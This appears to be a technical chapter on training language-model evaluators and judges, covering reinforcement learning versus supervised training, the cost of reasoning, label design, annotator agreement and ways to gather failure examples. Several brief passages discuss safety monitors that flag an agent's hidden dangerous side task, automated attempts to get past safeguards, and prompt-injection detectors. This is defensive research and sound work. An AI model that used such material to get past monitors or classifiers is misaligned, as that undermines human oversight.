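PPE is a benchmark that combines human preferences with answers that a program can check. The smaller Llama model scored 55.5% on it without any judge training, so DPO made that model slightly worse. The advantage of reinforcement learning is less clear on other tests. On RewardBench, another benchmark of response pairs, the larger DPO judge was half a point ahead, and on JudgeLM's own test the 7-billion-parameter *JudgeLRM* beat supervised fine-tuning by less than two points.

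When a strong teacher's reasoning is available, imitating it may provide most of the improvement. Liu and colleagues added GRPO after imitation and found that it mainly fixed the format. The imitating judges produced broken output, such as endless repetition, 5–10% of the time, and reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone agreed less with the teacher, by 0.8 points at 4 billion parameters and 3.4 at 8 billion. Reinforcement learning also took more compute, about 640 GPU-hours for 100 steps of GRPO compared with about 80 for a pass of supervised training.

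More elaborate rewards have had mixed results. Whitehouse and colleagues found no consistent gain from penalizing wrong verdicts or rewarding the correct format. Rewarding their 8-billion-parameter judge only when it chose the better response in both orders of presentation did help, raising the share of pairs it got right both ways from 39.1% to 43.9% on the checkable part of PPE. Longer reasoning helped when it came from a better teacher, but Chen, Hu and colleagues found no benefit from a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. Agreement with people stayed the same, and F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

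### Bare verdicts as preparation for reasoning

All these methods train on the reasoning. Martin and Roger found, to their surprise, that an evaluator can get better at reasoning without such training. They trained Qwen3-8B to give one-token verdicts on whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack. When they then let the model reason before scoring, which it had never done in this training, its AUROC was 0.94, up from 0.84 before training.

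They looked in their agent transcripts for the source of such gains. Before training, the model mentioned an agent's dangerous side task in its reasoning in only some of eight attempts at the same transcript. After training on verdicts, it did so in nearly all of them, and was more likely to then give a high suspicion score. Scores for harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold. Presumably the training makes signs of harm more prominent in the model's internal representation of the text, which the reasoning also starts from.

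They also compared this training with reinforcement learning on the same agent transcripts. The evaluator reasoned, gave a score from 0 to 100 and earned a reward if the score was on the correct side of 50. It made eight attempts at each text, and they dropped the groups in which all eight agreed. Training on bare verdicts alone did about as well as reinforcement learning, even when they tested both models with reasoning. The best model was trained on bare verdicts first and then with reinforcement learning. It began reinforcement learning with a higher reward than the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and its reward stayed higher throughout. The bare-verdict training included no worked examples of reasoning, which developers often use to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

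Martin and Roger don't propose bare-verdict training as a replacement, and they warn that their reinforcement learning setup was minimal and not highly tuned. With better settings, the head start might be worth less. Most of the evidence comes from a few tasks and one family of models. On GPT-OSS-20B, which always reasons before it answers, the benefit to reasoning was small and inconsistent.

Their last experiment used no true labels for training. The model reasoned before labelling each training text, learned to give those labels as bare verdicts, and then labelled the texts again. After five rounds it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. This can work because verdicts with reasoning are more accurate than bare ones, so training on them improves the model's bare verdicts. That training also improves the reasoning that produces the next set of labels. But if the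 reasoning is wrong about a whole class of texts, those errors become training labels and nothing in the loop corrects them. They had also used a labelled test set to choose the learning rate for their supervised training, so the method may not have been entirely free of labels.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the verdict

In the example of eight judgments, number 6 misread the leaflet but got the same advantage as the five sound ones, so its mistaken sentence about ten o'clock became more likely. A judgment with the wrong verdict may contain four correct observations and one slip, and all five become less likely. When the reward depends only on the verdict, training can separate useful tokens from harmful ones only through averages over many judgments.

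Evaluators often reach the right verdict with bad reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques of paired responses with critiques written by people. They estimated the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques at 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason. In mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. The figures for critiques are rough, because a model made the comparisons and a critique that differs from a person's may still be valid. Adding a reward for matching the human critique produced more accurate verdicts than rewarding the verdict alone. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training on verdicts alone made judges' reasons less consistent with people's, and that requiring both a correct verdict and a correct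 reason raised this consistency from 25% to 37%.

These rewards still give one number to a whole judgment. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, instead give every token its own target. Their training data contains pairs of responses, a label for each pair, and a sentence or two in which a person explains the choice. The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the prompt and the two responses, and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it also sees the person's explanation, and computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in the student's text. The loss is the average difference between the two distributions:

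L = (1/T) × Σ KL(student's distribution at t ‖ teacher's distribution at t)

T is the number of tokens, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. If the student starts to judge a story by its originality when the person cared about facts, the correction applies to the word that names the criterion.

Hong and colleagues found that some positions are more useful for training than others. They measured how much the explanation reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of the next-token distribution. At some positions, the explanation led the teacher to put nearly all its probability on one word, such as 0.97 on "Correctness". At others it increased the entropy. In the story example, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83, while the teacher spread its probability over several words related to accuracy. They suspected that training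 on positions where entropy dropped sharply encourages memorizing particular words, so they trained only on the 30% of positions in each judgment where the explanation reduced entropy least or increased it most.

The table gives the accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter judge on two benchmarks that differ from the training data, with selected categories from each.

| Category | Reinforcement learning on verdicts | Self-distillation, all tokens | Self-distillation, selected 30% |
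|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus on the question | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

For a 4-billion-parameter judge, the averages were 76.1%, 77.7% and 79.0%. The gains are in categories where the judge has to decide what matters, and reinforcement learning performs well where the criterion is obvious. An evaluator with a precise written criterion, such as the one for unsupported claims, might therefore gain less.

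The reinforcement learning judge never saw the human explanations, so some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from better credit assignment. The case for the selection rule is also weaker in the small model, where training on the opposite 30% of tokens gave 78.4%, better than using every token. In the large model, the opposite 30% did worse than using every token. The quality of the feedback matters too. Replacing the short human explanations with much longer rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8 lowered the small judge's average to 77.7% with selection and 75.6% without it, which is below reinforcement learning on verdicts alone.

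### Is the reasoning worth its cost?

Liu and colleagues provide the closest comparison at equal data. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges on the same pairwise labels. The judge that gave only a verdict matched the teacher's choice 90.0% of the time, and the one that reasoned first matched it 94.8% of the time, up from 79.8% and 85.0% before training. After training, the reasoning judge disagreed with the teacher about half as often as the direct one, but it had also learned from the teacher's explanations, so only the labels were equal. For scores from 0 to 9, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters reached an agreement of 87.8, which was higher than the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote 200 tokens of reasoning and 1.5 points below the one that wrote 982.

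Reasoning can raise an evaluator's accuracy but make it worse at tasks where false alarms must be rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to detect unsafe text. Reasoning raised its accuracy, but at a threshold that kept the false positive rate to at most 1%, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. By the time the model reaches its verdict, the reasoning has usually pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. In one case, the probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Confident mistakes like this score as high as the real positives, so no threshold separates them. A higher AUROC, like that measured by Martin and Roger, doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all thresholds.

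The same general pattern held for unsupported answers, with exceptions. On questions about COVID-19 research, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the evaluator's scores with and without reasoning raised recall to 79.2%, but required running the evaluator twice.

Reasoning before the verdict lengthens a judge's output much more than it increases the computation. A direct verdict takes one output token, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues' pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning and Liu and colleagues' high-effort judge averaged 982. If the input has 2,000 tokens, which the model must process either way, 982 more add only about 50% to the computation. The delay grows by much more, because the model reads input tokens in parallel but writes output tokens one at a time. On a service that charges five times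 as much for output tokens as for input tokens, the verdict would cost about 3.4 times as much. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B as a prompted judge and found that reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.82 times as much computation.

Sampling many judgments and taking a vote uses far more compute for a smaller gain. Voting over 32 samples per verdict raised the accuracy of Whitehouse and colleagues' judges on PPE by 1.5 points for the small model and 0.8 for the large one.

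A developer can also reserve reasoning for the texts that need it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little in safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. The researchers trained a router, a program that decides for each text whether the judge should reason, within a fixed budget. Routing offers less benefit with larger models, whose direct verdicts are already more accurate.

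## Designing the labels

An evaluator learns its criterion from labelled examples. If annotators interpret the criterion differently, the evaluator learns a blend of their interpretations. The developer therefore needs a labelling rule that two careful people would apply in the same way.

### From a vague criterion to a rule

A first draft for the running example could be one sentence: mark an answer positive if it contains a claim that the document does not support. This is enough for the answer that the pharmacy opens at nine every day. But suppose the leaflet gives the opening time as nine o'clock, Monday to Friday, and has no other information for visitors. The draft leaves these two answers undecided:

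- "You can go there at ten on Tuesday." The leaflet has no closing time. Most readers would assume that a pharmacy that opens at nine is still open at ten, but a strict annotator could object that it might close at half past nine.
- "The pharmacy opens at nine on weekdays. Take proof of identity if you are collecting medicine for someone else." The second sentence may be good advice, but it comes from outside the leaflet.

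Two annotators could disagree about either answer without being careless. A fuller rule has to settle four points:

| Point | One possible decision |
|---|---|
| Unit judged | The whole answer, which is positive if at least one claim in it is unsupported |
| Claim | Any statement that could be true or false, including one that a piece of advice implies; greetings and questions don't count |
| Support | A sensible reader with no other information about this pharmacy would conclude it from the leaflet |
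| Unclear cases | The annotator chooses "unclear" and writes down why, and a second person decides |

Under this rule, the Tuesday answer is a negative and the proof-of-identity answer is a positive. Another developer might exempt general advice because flagging helpful sentences would annoy users. Either rule can work if everyone applies it.

The rule should be especially clear about how to treat outside knowledge. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's survey, describes a test in which language models had to spot invented content in text. More than half of their failures involved statements that were factually true but conflicted with the given source. An annotator who knows the subject can easily make the same mistake.

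The choice of unit to label affects both cost and accuracy. Labeling each claim shows where an answer is wrong, and an answer with six claims yields six labels instead of one. But if an answer is accepted only when all its claims are, an annotator who wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims will reject 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of answers with six supported claims. Checking each rejected claim a second time would remove most of these errors at little cost.

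### Yes/no labels, scales, pairs and narrow questions

The rule above produces a yes or a no, which is only one of the usual formats.

| Format | Work for annotators | What the evaluator can express | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | One decision per text | Whether the text has the fault, with a probability | How serious the fault is |
| Scale, such as 1–5 | One decision, with a description of every mark to keep in mind | Degrees of quality | A fixed meaning for each mark, since people use scales differently |
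| Pairwise preference | Two texts to read for each label | Which text is better, even if the difference is small | Whether either text is acceptable |
| Several narrow questions | One decision per question | Which faults a text has | An overall verdict, unless a further rule combines the answers |

The main argument for yes/no labels is that the results are easy to act on. The survey cites an early study that used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether summaries were consistent with their source. When the model rated summaries from 1 to 10, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.27 to 0.46, but a developer couldn't tell from that what would go wrong in use. When it answered yes or no, it accepted more than 95% of the consistent summaries but caught only 30–60% of the inconsistent ones, so a developer would know that it misses too many to be used as a filter.

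The usual objection to yes/no labels is that many qualities come in degrees. If the label records only whether an answer contains an error, a wrong opening time and a wrong dose both get a "yes", though only the wrong dose is dangerous. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine developers graded a language model's outputs as good or bad. One had the related complaint that occasional failures were acceptable for some criteria but never for others, and wanted to set a different tolerance for each.

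For unsupported claims, a second yes/no question, such as whether believing the claim could harm a reader, can handle most of this. Yes/no questions are harder to answer for qualities like clarity or persuasiveness, which have no natural dividing line, so the labels for middling texts are close to arbitrary. The survey recommends pairwise comparison for such qualities and direct verdicts for faithfulness to a source.

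One weakness of pairwise labels is that they combine two judgments, how the responses differ and which differences matter. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) separated the two by having 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. Among the 19 models left after excluding two whose attribute comparisons depended heavily on response order, two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges that chose the same winner.

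In one pair, which compared two home workout plans, all 19 judges found plan B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found plan A more insightful. They split 8 to 11 on which plan was better because they weighted the two qualities differently. Cao and colleagues used each judge's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to different qualities. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Seven people who judged 21 contested pairs showed the same pattern, agreeing 92.8% of the time on attributes but 57.6% of the time on which response was better overall.

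These averages somewhat overstate agreement on the attribute questions, because a comparison counted only if each judge chose the same response in both orders of presentation, which removes many of the difficult cases. Agreement also varied a lot between attributes, and a narrow question can still be hard. Judges that chose different winners agreed 89.2% of the time on which response had more hallucinations (invented content), but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate.

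Narrow questions help when labels are scarce. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and used labels only to learn each attribute's weight. With 256 labels from each of their 17 data sources, this reweighting raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's agreement with the reference labels from 66.7% to 70.8%, while fine-tuning the model on the same number of labels left it at 66.4%. With all the training data, fine-tuning reached 73.5% and reweighting 71.6%. The pattern was similar for two of the other three models, and for the third, reweighting was better with both amounts of data. A developer with a few thousand overall preferences might therefore get more from them by asking an existing model narrow questions and fitting the weights than by fine-tuning it.

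Annotators may find narrow questions easier too. Three of the nine developers in the study by Shankar and colleagues had trouble keeping all the criteria in mind while giving one overall grade and wanted to grade each criterion separately.

### How well do annotators agree?

Two annotators who label the same texts will show whether a rule is clear. The simplest measure is the share of texts that get the same label from both, but this can be high by chance when one label is much more common. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

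κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each annotator assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people label 100 answers:

| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: negative | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

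They agree on 85 answers, so p₀ is 0.85. By chance, both would choose "positive" for 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of answers and "negative" for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so pₑ is 0.65. Kappa is 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57, which people often describe as moderate agreement. The 85% figure overstates their agreement because, as the table shows, both annotators flagged only 15 of the 30 answers that at least one of them flagged.

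Kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. Rank correlation or weighted kappa, which gives larger gaps more weight, is better suited to rating scales.

### Why wrong labels hurt twice

Wrong labels first cause harm in training, where consistent errors are worse than random ones. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, an evaluator that fits the data as well as possible gives clear positives a score of 0.9 instead of 1. It will be underconfident and need more examples, but it can still learn the criterion because most labels are correct. If annotators regularly overlook a change from "weekdays" to "every day", however, the evaluator learns to accept answers with that error.

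The second harm is to the test. If an evaluator is right with probability a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong independently of its mistakes, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 90%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. These scores are too low, and they are closer together than the true accuracies, which makes it harder to tell which evaluator is better. If the annotators make consistent mistakes and the evaluator learns them, the test can't detect this because the evaluator's verdicts match the faulty labels.

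The highest accuracy an evaluator can reach is a little above the rate at which people agree with each other, though developers often treat that rate as the limit. If two annotators each independently mislabel 10% of texts, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of texts, while a perfect evaluator would match either of them on 90%. On a large test, a score well above 90% would suggest that the evaluator has learned to reproduce some of the annotators' errors.

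Having more annotators label each text raises the limit. If three annotators vote independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting is most useful for the test set, which is small and which the developer uses to interpret every result.

### An example with experts: TASTE

Some criteria are so hard to apply that even experts barely agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each score had a description, from a typical language model's idea at 1 to an experienced full-time researcher's at 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

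Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Chance agreement would be 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and confidence alone raised it only slightly. Agreement was clearly better than chance for preferences that researchers held strongly after a discussion, but that result comes from just 65 comparisons. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. To get enough pairs, the benchmark also includes comparisons between proposals written for different prompts.

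The finished benchmark has 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers match its labels 77% of the time. The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, and most of the scores were indistinguishable from guessing.

The 77% is a rough figure too. For many pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. If everyone's errors were independent and equally common, 77% agreement would mean that each person was right about 87% of the time, and a perfect model would score about the same. A score of 60% is far below both 77% and 87%, so noisy labels alone don't explain it.

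Part of the shortfall came from the models' failure to follow the rule that a proposal should be judged without regard to how well it answered its prompt. The models received the same instructions as the researchers, but for pairs with a shared prompt, 42% of the reasons they gave still relied on the prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt from the input, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. If a rule excludes certain information, the safest course is to keep it out of the evaluator's input.

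The filters that made these labels usable also made the benchmark unrepresentative, because it contains only pairs on which one researcher was sure of a large difference. Its 77% figure therefore does not apply to ordinary comparisons, where agreement was close to chance. Labeling also took a lot of time. The schedule allowed each researcher two and a half hours for every five prompts, or 90 hours in all, which is about an hour of expert time for each pair in the benchmark.

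### Unclear cases, ties and soft labels

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More careful reading would not have resolved some of the other disagreements. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

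A developer can fix the misreadings and keep the real disagreements. One way to keep them is a soft label, which records the share q of annotators who chose "positive". The loss for an evaluator with score s becomes

L = −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

If three of five annotators flag a text, the soft label q is 0.6 and the loss is lowest at a score of 0.6. A majority vote would make the label "positive" and push the score towards 1. Training with soft labels therefore leads the evaluator to give contested texts middling scores, which a program can use to pass them to a person. Soft labels need several annotators per text, and even five give only a rough estimate. If 60% of all possible annotators would flag a text, the share among five has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

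Ties in pairwise labels work the same way. A tie sets q to 0.5, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when both responses have the same score. The instructions for *TASTE* encouraged ties, on the grounds that a few reliable preferences were worth more than many forced ones.

An "unclear" label is useful when the text itself makes a decision impossible, such as when a page of the leaflet is missing. Some annotators will also use it to avoid difficult decisions, so the pharmacy rule requires a reason. If many unclear cases share a reason, the rule needs another sentence to cover them. The rest can become a third class, if a person is available to handle them, or the developer can leave them out of training. Leaving them out of the test makes the evaluator look better than it is, because such texts will also appear in use. Reporting results on them separately avoids this.

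### When the criteria change during labelling

Labelling rules usually change once people apply them to texts. Shankar and colleagues gave nine developers a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, writes automatic checks for them and asks the user to grade some outputs. The task was to extract the names of entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. As they graded, five of the developers wanted to add criteria for faults they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

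Two developers at first rejected any output that included anything other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they required only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another criterion banned hashtags, and two people interpreted it differently. For a tweet with the tag "#Nike", one wanted the output to omit Nike, and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. One developer twice marked an output as bad solely to stay consistent with earlier grades.

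The study was small, and its participants invented criteria for an unfamiliar task in about an hour. Trained annotators with a finished rule would probably drift less. But drift is a serious problem for training data, because labels from the first day may follow a different rule from those of the last. The remedy is to label a trial batch, revise the rule, and then use the revised rule to label everything, including the trial batch. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

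Some revisions clarify the rule, and others merely lower the standard because so many outputs fail it. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have been the second kind. Before accepting such a revision, a developer should ask whether the people who use the outputs would accept it too.

### Who or what assigns the labels

People are the natural source of labels when the criterion depends on what people want, but they are slow and poorly suited to some tasks. For example, several developers using EvalGen didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, which a short program can check exactly.

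A stronger model can label far more text than people can for the same money, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled the training data for the open judges of 2023. Its mistakes are harder to find because they are consistent. Cao and colleagues estimated the weight each judge gave to different attributes, using separate halves of the data. The weights barely changed between halves but differed considerably between judges. A model that gives too little weight to correctness will therefore do so throughout the dataset, and labelling everything twice with the same model won't reveal it. The evaluator may also learn to favour its teacher's style. Comparing the teacher's labels with people's labels on a few hundred of the same texts would show how far the teacher can be trusted.

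The third source is a specification that sets the label before the text is written. In the running example, a program could take a supported answer and prompt a model to change one detail so that the leaflet no longer supports it. Martin and Roger also set the labels first for their data on cyberattacks. They started with a written policy on which requests to block and which to allow, then had a model invent situations of both kinds and write matching conversations. This produced 53,333 labeled conversations.

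Such labels are correct only if the generator wrote what it was asked to write. It sometimes writes a supported claim when asked for an unsupported one, or accidentally adds a second fault. Martin and Roger had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, check each conversation against the policy, and this filtering removed about one in eight. They had also told the generator to avoid ambiguous cases, which makes the labels more reliable but gives the evaluator little practice on such cases. This method determines both which texts are labeled and who labels them, though the two can be decided separately.

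### The words for the verdict

The last choice is the word or symbol that stands for each label. This choice seems to matter little for a trained evaluator. Switching from "1" and "0" to "yes" and "no" made no difference to Martin and Roger's model, and neither did rewording the question. Other models can be more sensitive, and swapping the words for yes and no changed the answers of some hosted decision models.

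A yes-or-no label works better when the meaning of "yes" is obvious. The questions "Does the answer contain an unsupported claim?" and "Is the answer supported?" collect the same information but have opposite answers, so annotators and programmers are more likely to make mistakes when a dataset mixes the two forms.

If the first label token always means "unsupported" in training, an evaluator that has to work with many sets of labels can learn to connect unsupported claims directly with that token and ignore the definitions in the prompt. It will then fail when a new task gives the token another meaning. Dai and colleagues saw this happen when they kept each token's meaning fixed.

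Shuffling which token stands for which label from one training example to the next forces the model to read the label definitions. With two labels, each token means "unsupported" in half the examples, so a model that ignores the definitions can't do better than 50%, however well it understands the answer it is judging. The same evaluator can then take on new labels without further training. An evaluator with one permanent criterion gains little from shuffling and can use plain "yes" and "no".

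## Collecting good, bad and borderline examples

A developer who has just fine-tuned a generator already has thousands of texts, but most are unsuitable for training an evaluator because developers usually filter generator data to keep good outputs. For example, if a model writes ten answers to a question, the developer may keep the best and discard the other nine. Those nine are more useful for training an evaluator because they show how the model actually fails.

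*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that even a generator became less safe when trained only on the safe part of its data, and that adding unsafe texts rewritten in an educational style helped. The rewritten texts were still good examples for a generator to imitate, but an evaluator needs bad texts left unaltered and labeled.

### When the source gives the label away

Suppose the developer takes 1,000 supported answers that pharmacy staff wrote and prompts a model to write 1,000 unsupported ones. Every label is correct and the classes are balanced. But an evaluator can classify every example correctly by learning to recognize machine-written text, without checking any answer against the leaflet. It will also score perfectly on a test set made the same way. In use, a model writes all the answers, so the evaluator labels them all unsupported.

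Telling the sources apart is easy. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) describes a classifier that only counts words, giving rarer words more weight. It identified which of seven models had written a passage with 98.7% accuracy, and separated machine-written from human text with an AUROC above 0.9999. Paraphrasing the machine texts cut the accuracy to 53.1% but left the AUROC above 0.9999. The human texts came from one corpus, so this doesn't prove that machine text is always recognizable. But a training set whose human texts all come from one corpus has the same weakness, and paraphrasing one class won't fix it.

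In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) measured how fake news detectors fail when their real and fake training articles come from different sources. They had ChatGPT paraphrase real news articles and write fake ones, with prompts meant to hide the usual signs of machine writing, and added real and fake articles written by people. Detectors trained on human-written real news and machine-written fake news classified most human-written fake news as real. When all the real training articles were machine-written and all the fake ones human-written, a detector caught only 4.41% of machine-written fakes. Replacing a third of the fake training articles with machine-written ones raised this to 98.04%. The detectors still treated real and fake machine-written articles somewhat differently, so they had not ignored the content completely.

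The remedy is to keep the share of positives the same within every source. If a model wrote 90% of the unsupported answers and 10% of the supported ones, and the classes are equal in size, the source alone still predicts the label 90% of the time. "Source" includes anything about how a text was produced. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of a detector of machine-written Russian text, reports that changing only the formatting flipped a verdict.

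For unsupported claims, the simplest way to get both classes from one source is to have the same generators answer the same questions from the same leaflets, then label the answers. A weak generator will produce more answers with unsupported claims than a strong one, so the evaluator could still use a generator's style to help predict the label. The developer can correct this by discarding some answers from each generator's more common class.

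### Four ways to obtain failures

For a leaflet that gives only the weekday opening time of nine o'clock, each method tends to produce a different kind of bad answer:

| Method | A typical unsupported answer | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a weak generator | "The pharmacy never closes and has free parking." | Crude errors |
| Sampling from a strong generator | "It opens at nine, so Saturday morning is a good time to go." | Realistic errors, but few of them |
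| Editing a good answer | "The pharmacy opens at eight on weekdays." | One clean, isolated error |
| Writing from a specification | "Yes, the pharmacy is definitely open at weekends." | Explicit errors of the kinds the author thought of |
| Mining the evaluator's errors | "You can go any day from nine," which the evaluator passed | Many wrong labels |

Sampling gives the most realistic failures, but finding them can take a lot of labelling. At the 21% rate that Ouyang and colleagues measured for InstructGPT, collecting 1,000 failures means labelling about 4,800 answers. With a better generator that fails 2% of the time, it means labelling 50,000. A developer can raise the failure rate by making the task harder. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of benchmarks for invented content, describes one dataset built by withholding the document needed to answer each question, and another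 built by selecting real user questions likely to cause failures. The model still produces the errors itself, but the harder task distorts the mix. A model with no leaflet invents whole answers, whereas a model with one is more likely to stretch "weekdays" to "every day".

Editing a good example to add an error takes little work, and the developer knows exactly where the error is. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on machine translation, describes a 2021 method in which a program damaged a good sentence and a model reconstructed it as something fluent but wrong. It also reports a later objection that real translation failures are different in kind, such as output detached from the source text. *OptArgus* (2026), which covers errors in mathematical models written by AI, notes that a single natural example may also contain several interacting errors. If only the unsupported answers are edited,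 the evaluator may learn to detect signs of editing, so some supported answers should get harmless edits too.

With a written specification, the developer can ask for any number of rare failures, but the set will lack any kind of failure the specification omits. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) used strong models to write four types of faulty code completions, and lists among its limitations real faults outside those types, such as loops that run one step too many or too few.

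Mining starts from an evaluator that already exists. The developer runs it on labelled texts, collects the ones it gets wrong and trains on more like them. This directs effort to the right places, but it also collects wrong labels. With a again as the evaluator's true accuracy and e as the share of wrong labels, the share of its apparent errors that are really label errors is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

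If 2% of labels are wrong, the label is at fault in 28% of the apparent errors made by an evaluator that is right 95% of the time, and in 67% of those made by one that is right 99% of the time. So the better the evaluator, the larger the share of its apparent errors that someone has to check by hand. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its own guard models, reviewers examined 1,420 apparent failures on public benchmarks and blamed the benchmark's label for 51.5% of them. They blamed the label for 77% of the harmful prompts the model had supposedly missed, but only 3% of its supposed false alarms. The company was judging its own model by its own policy, so the 77% may be too high. The 3% is more credible because it counts against the model.

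Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem at Anthropic, which they describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They were training evaluators to block help with chemical weapons, and used a model to generate attempts to get past the safeguards. When they trained on every attempt that seemed to succeed, the evaluators began to flag harmless prompts. Many of those attempts had never obtained an answer to the harmful question and only added noise. The researchers kept the attempts that had worked and added about as many harmless questions on the same topics. Together, these attempts and questions usually made up less than 2% of the training data.

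### Near misses

A near miss is an example that closely resembles examples with the opposite label. Without near misses in its training data, an evaluator can learn to rely on rough cues. If the unsupported answers often mention weekends and the supported ones never do, the evaluator can learn to treat the word "Saturday" as a sign that an answer is unsupported, even when the source leaflet gives Saturday hours.

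The strongest version for the running example varies the leaflet as well as the answer:

| | Leaflet: opens at nine | Leaflet: opens at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: "It opens at nine." | Supported | Unsupported |
| Answer: "It opens at ten." | Unsupported | Supported |

Each answer and each leaflet appears once with each label. An evaluator that reads only the answer, or only the leaflet, can't do better than 50% on these four examples, so it has to compare the two. *Shieldstral* (2026) applies the same idea to harmful content by keeping the text and changing the question. A text that promotes violence is a positive for a question about violence and a negative for a question about a harm it doesn't contain. This produces more negatives than positives, because any text contains only a few of the possible kinds of harm.

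Near misses may help only with texts similar to them. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related texts taken from public collections. Adding harmless near misses to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in a similar style, but most of the false alarms on the public texts remained, and adding more of the same near misses didn't help. Shire and Kim did not try near misses drawn from the public collections. This is a reason to take the pharmacy evaluator's near misses from real answers wherever possible, and to invent them only to fill gaps.

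### Building pairs on a large scale

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes the most thorough use of paired examples among recent guard models. The evaluator checks whether a user's prompt is safe to pass on to a chat model. Astroware AI started with 46 written policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on everyday ones such as education and programming, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists words that also appear in legitimate prompts, along with the legitimate uses most easily confused with it. The entry for arson, for instance, includes the word "accelerant" and lists fire-investigation reports as a likely source of false alarms.

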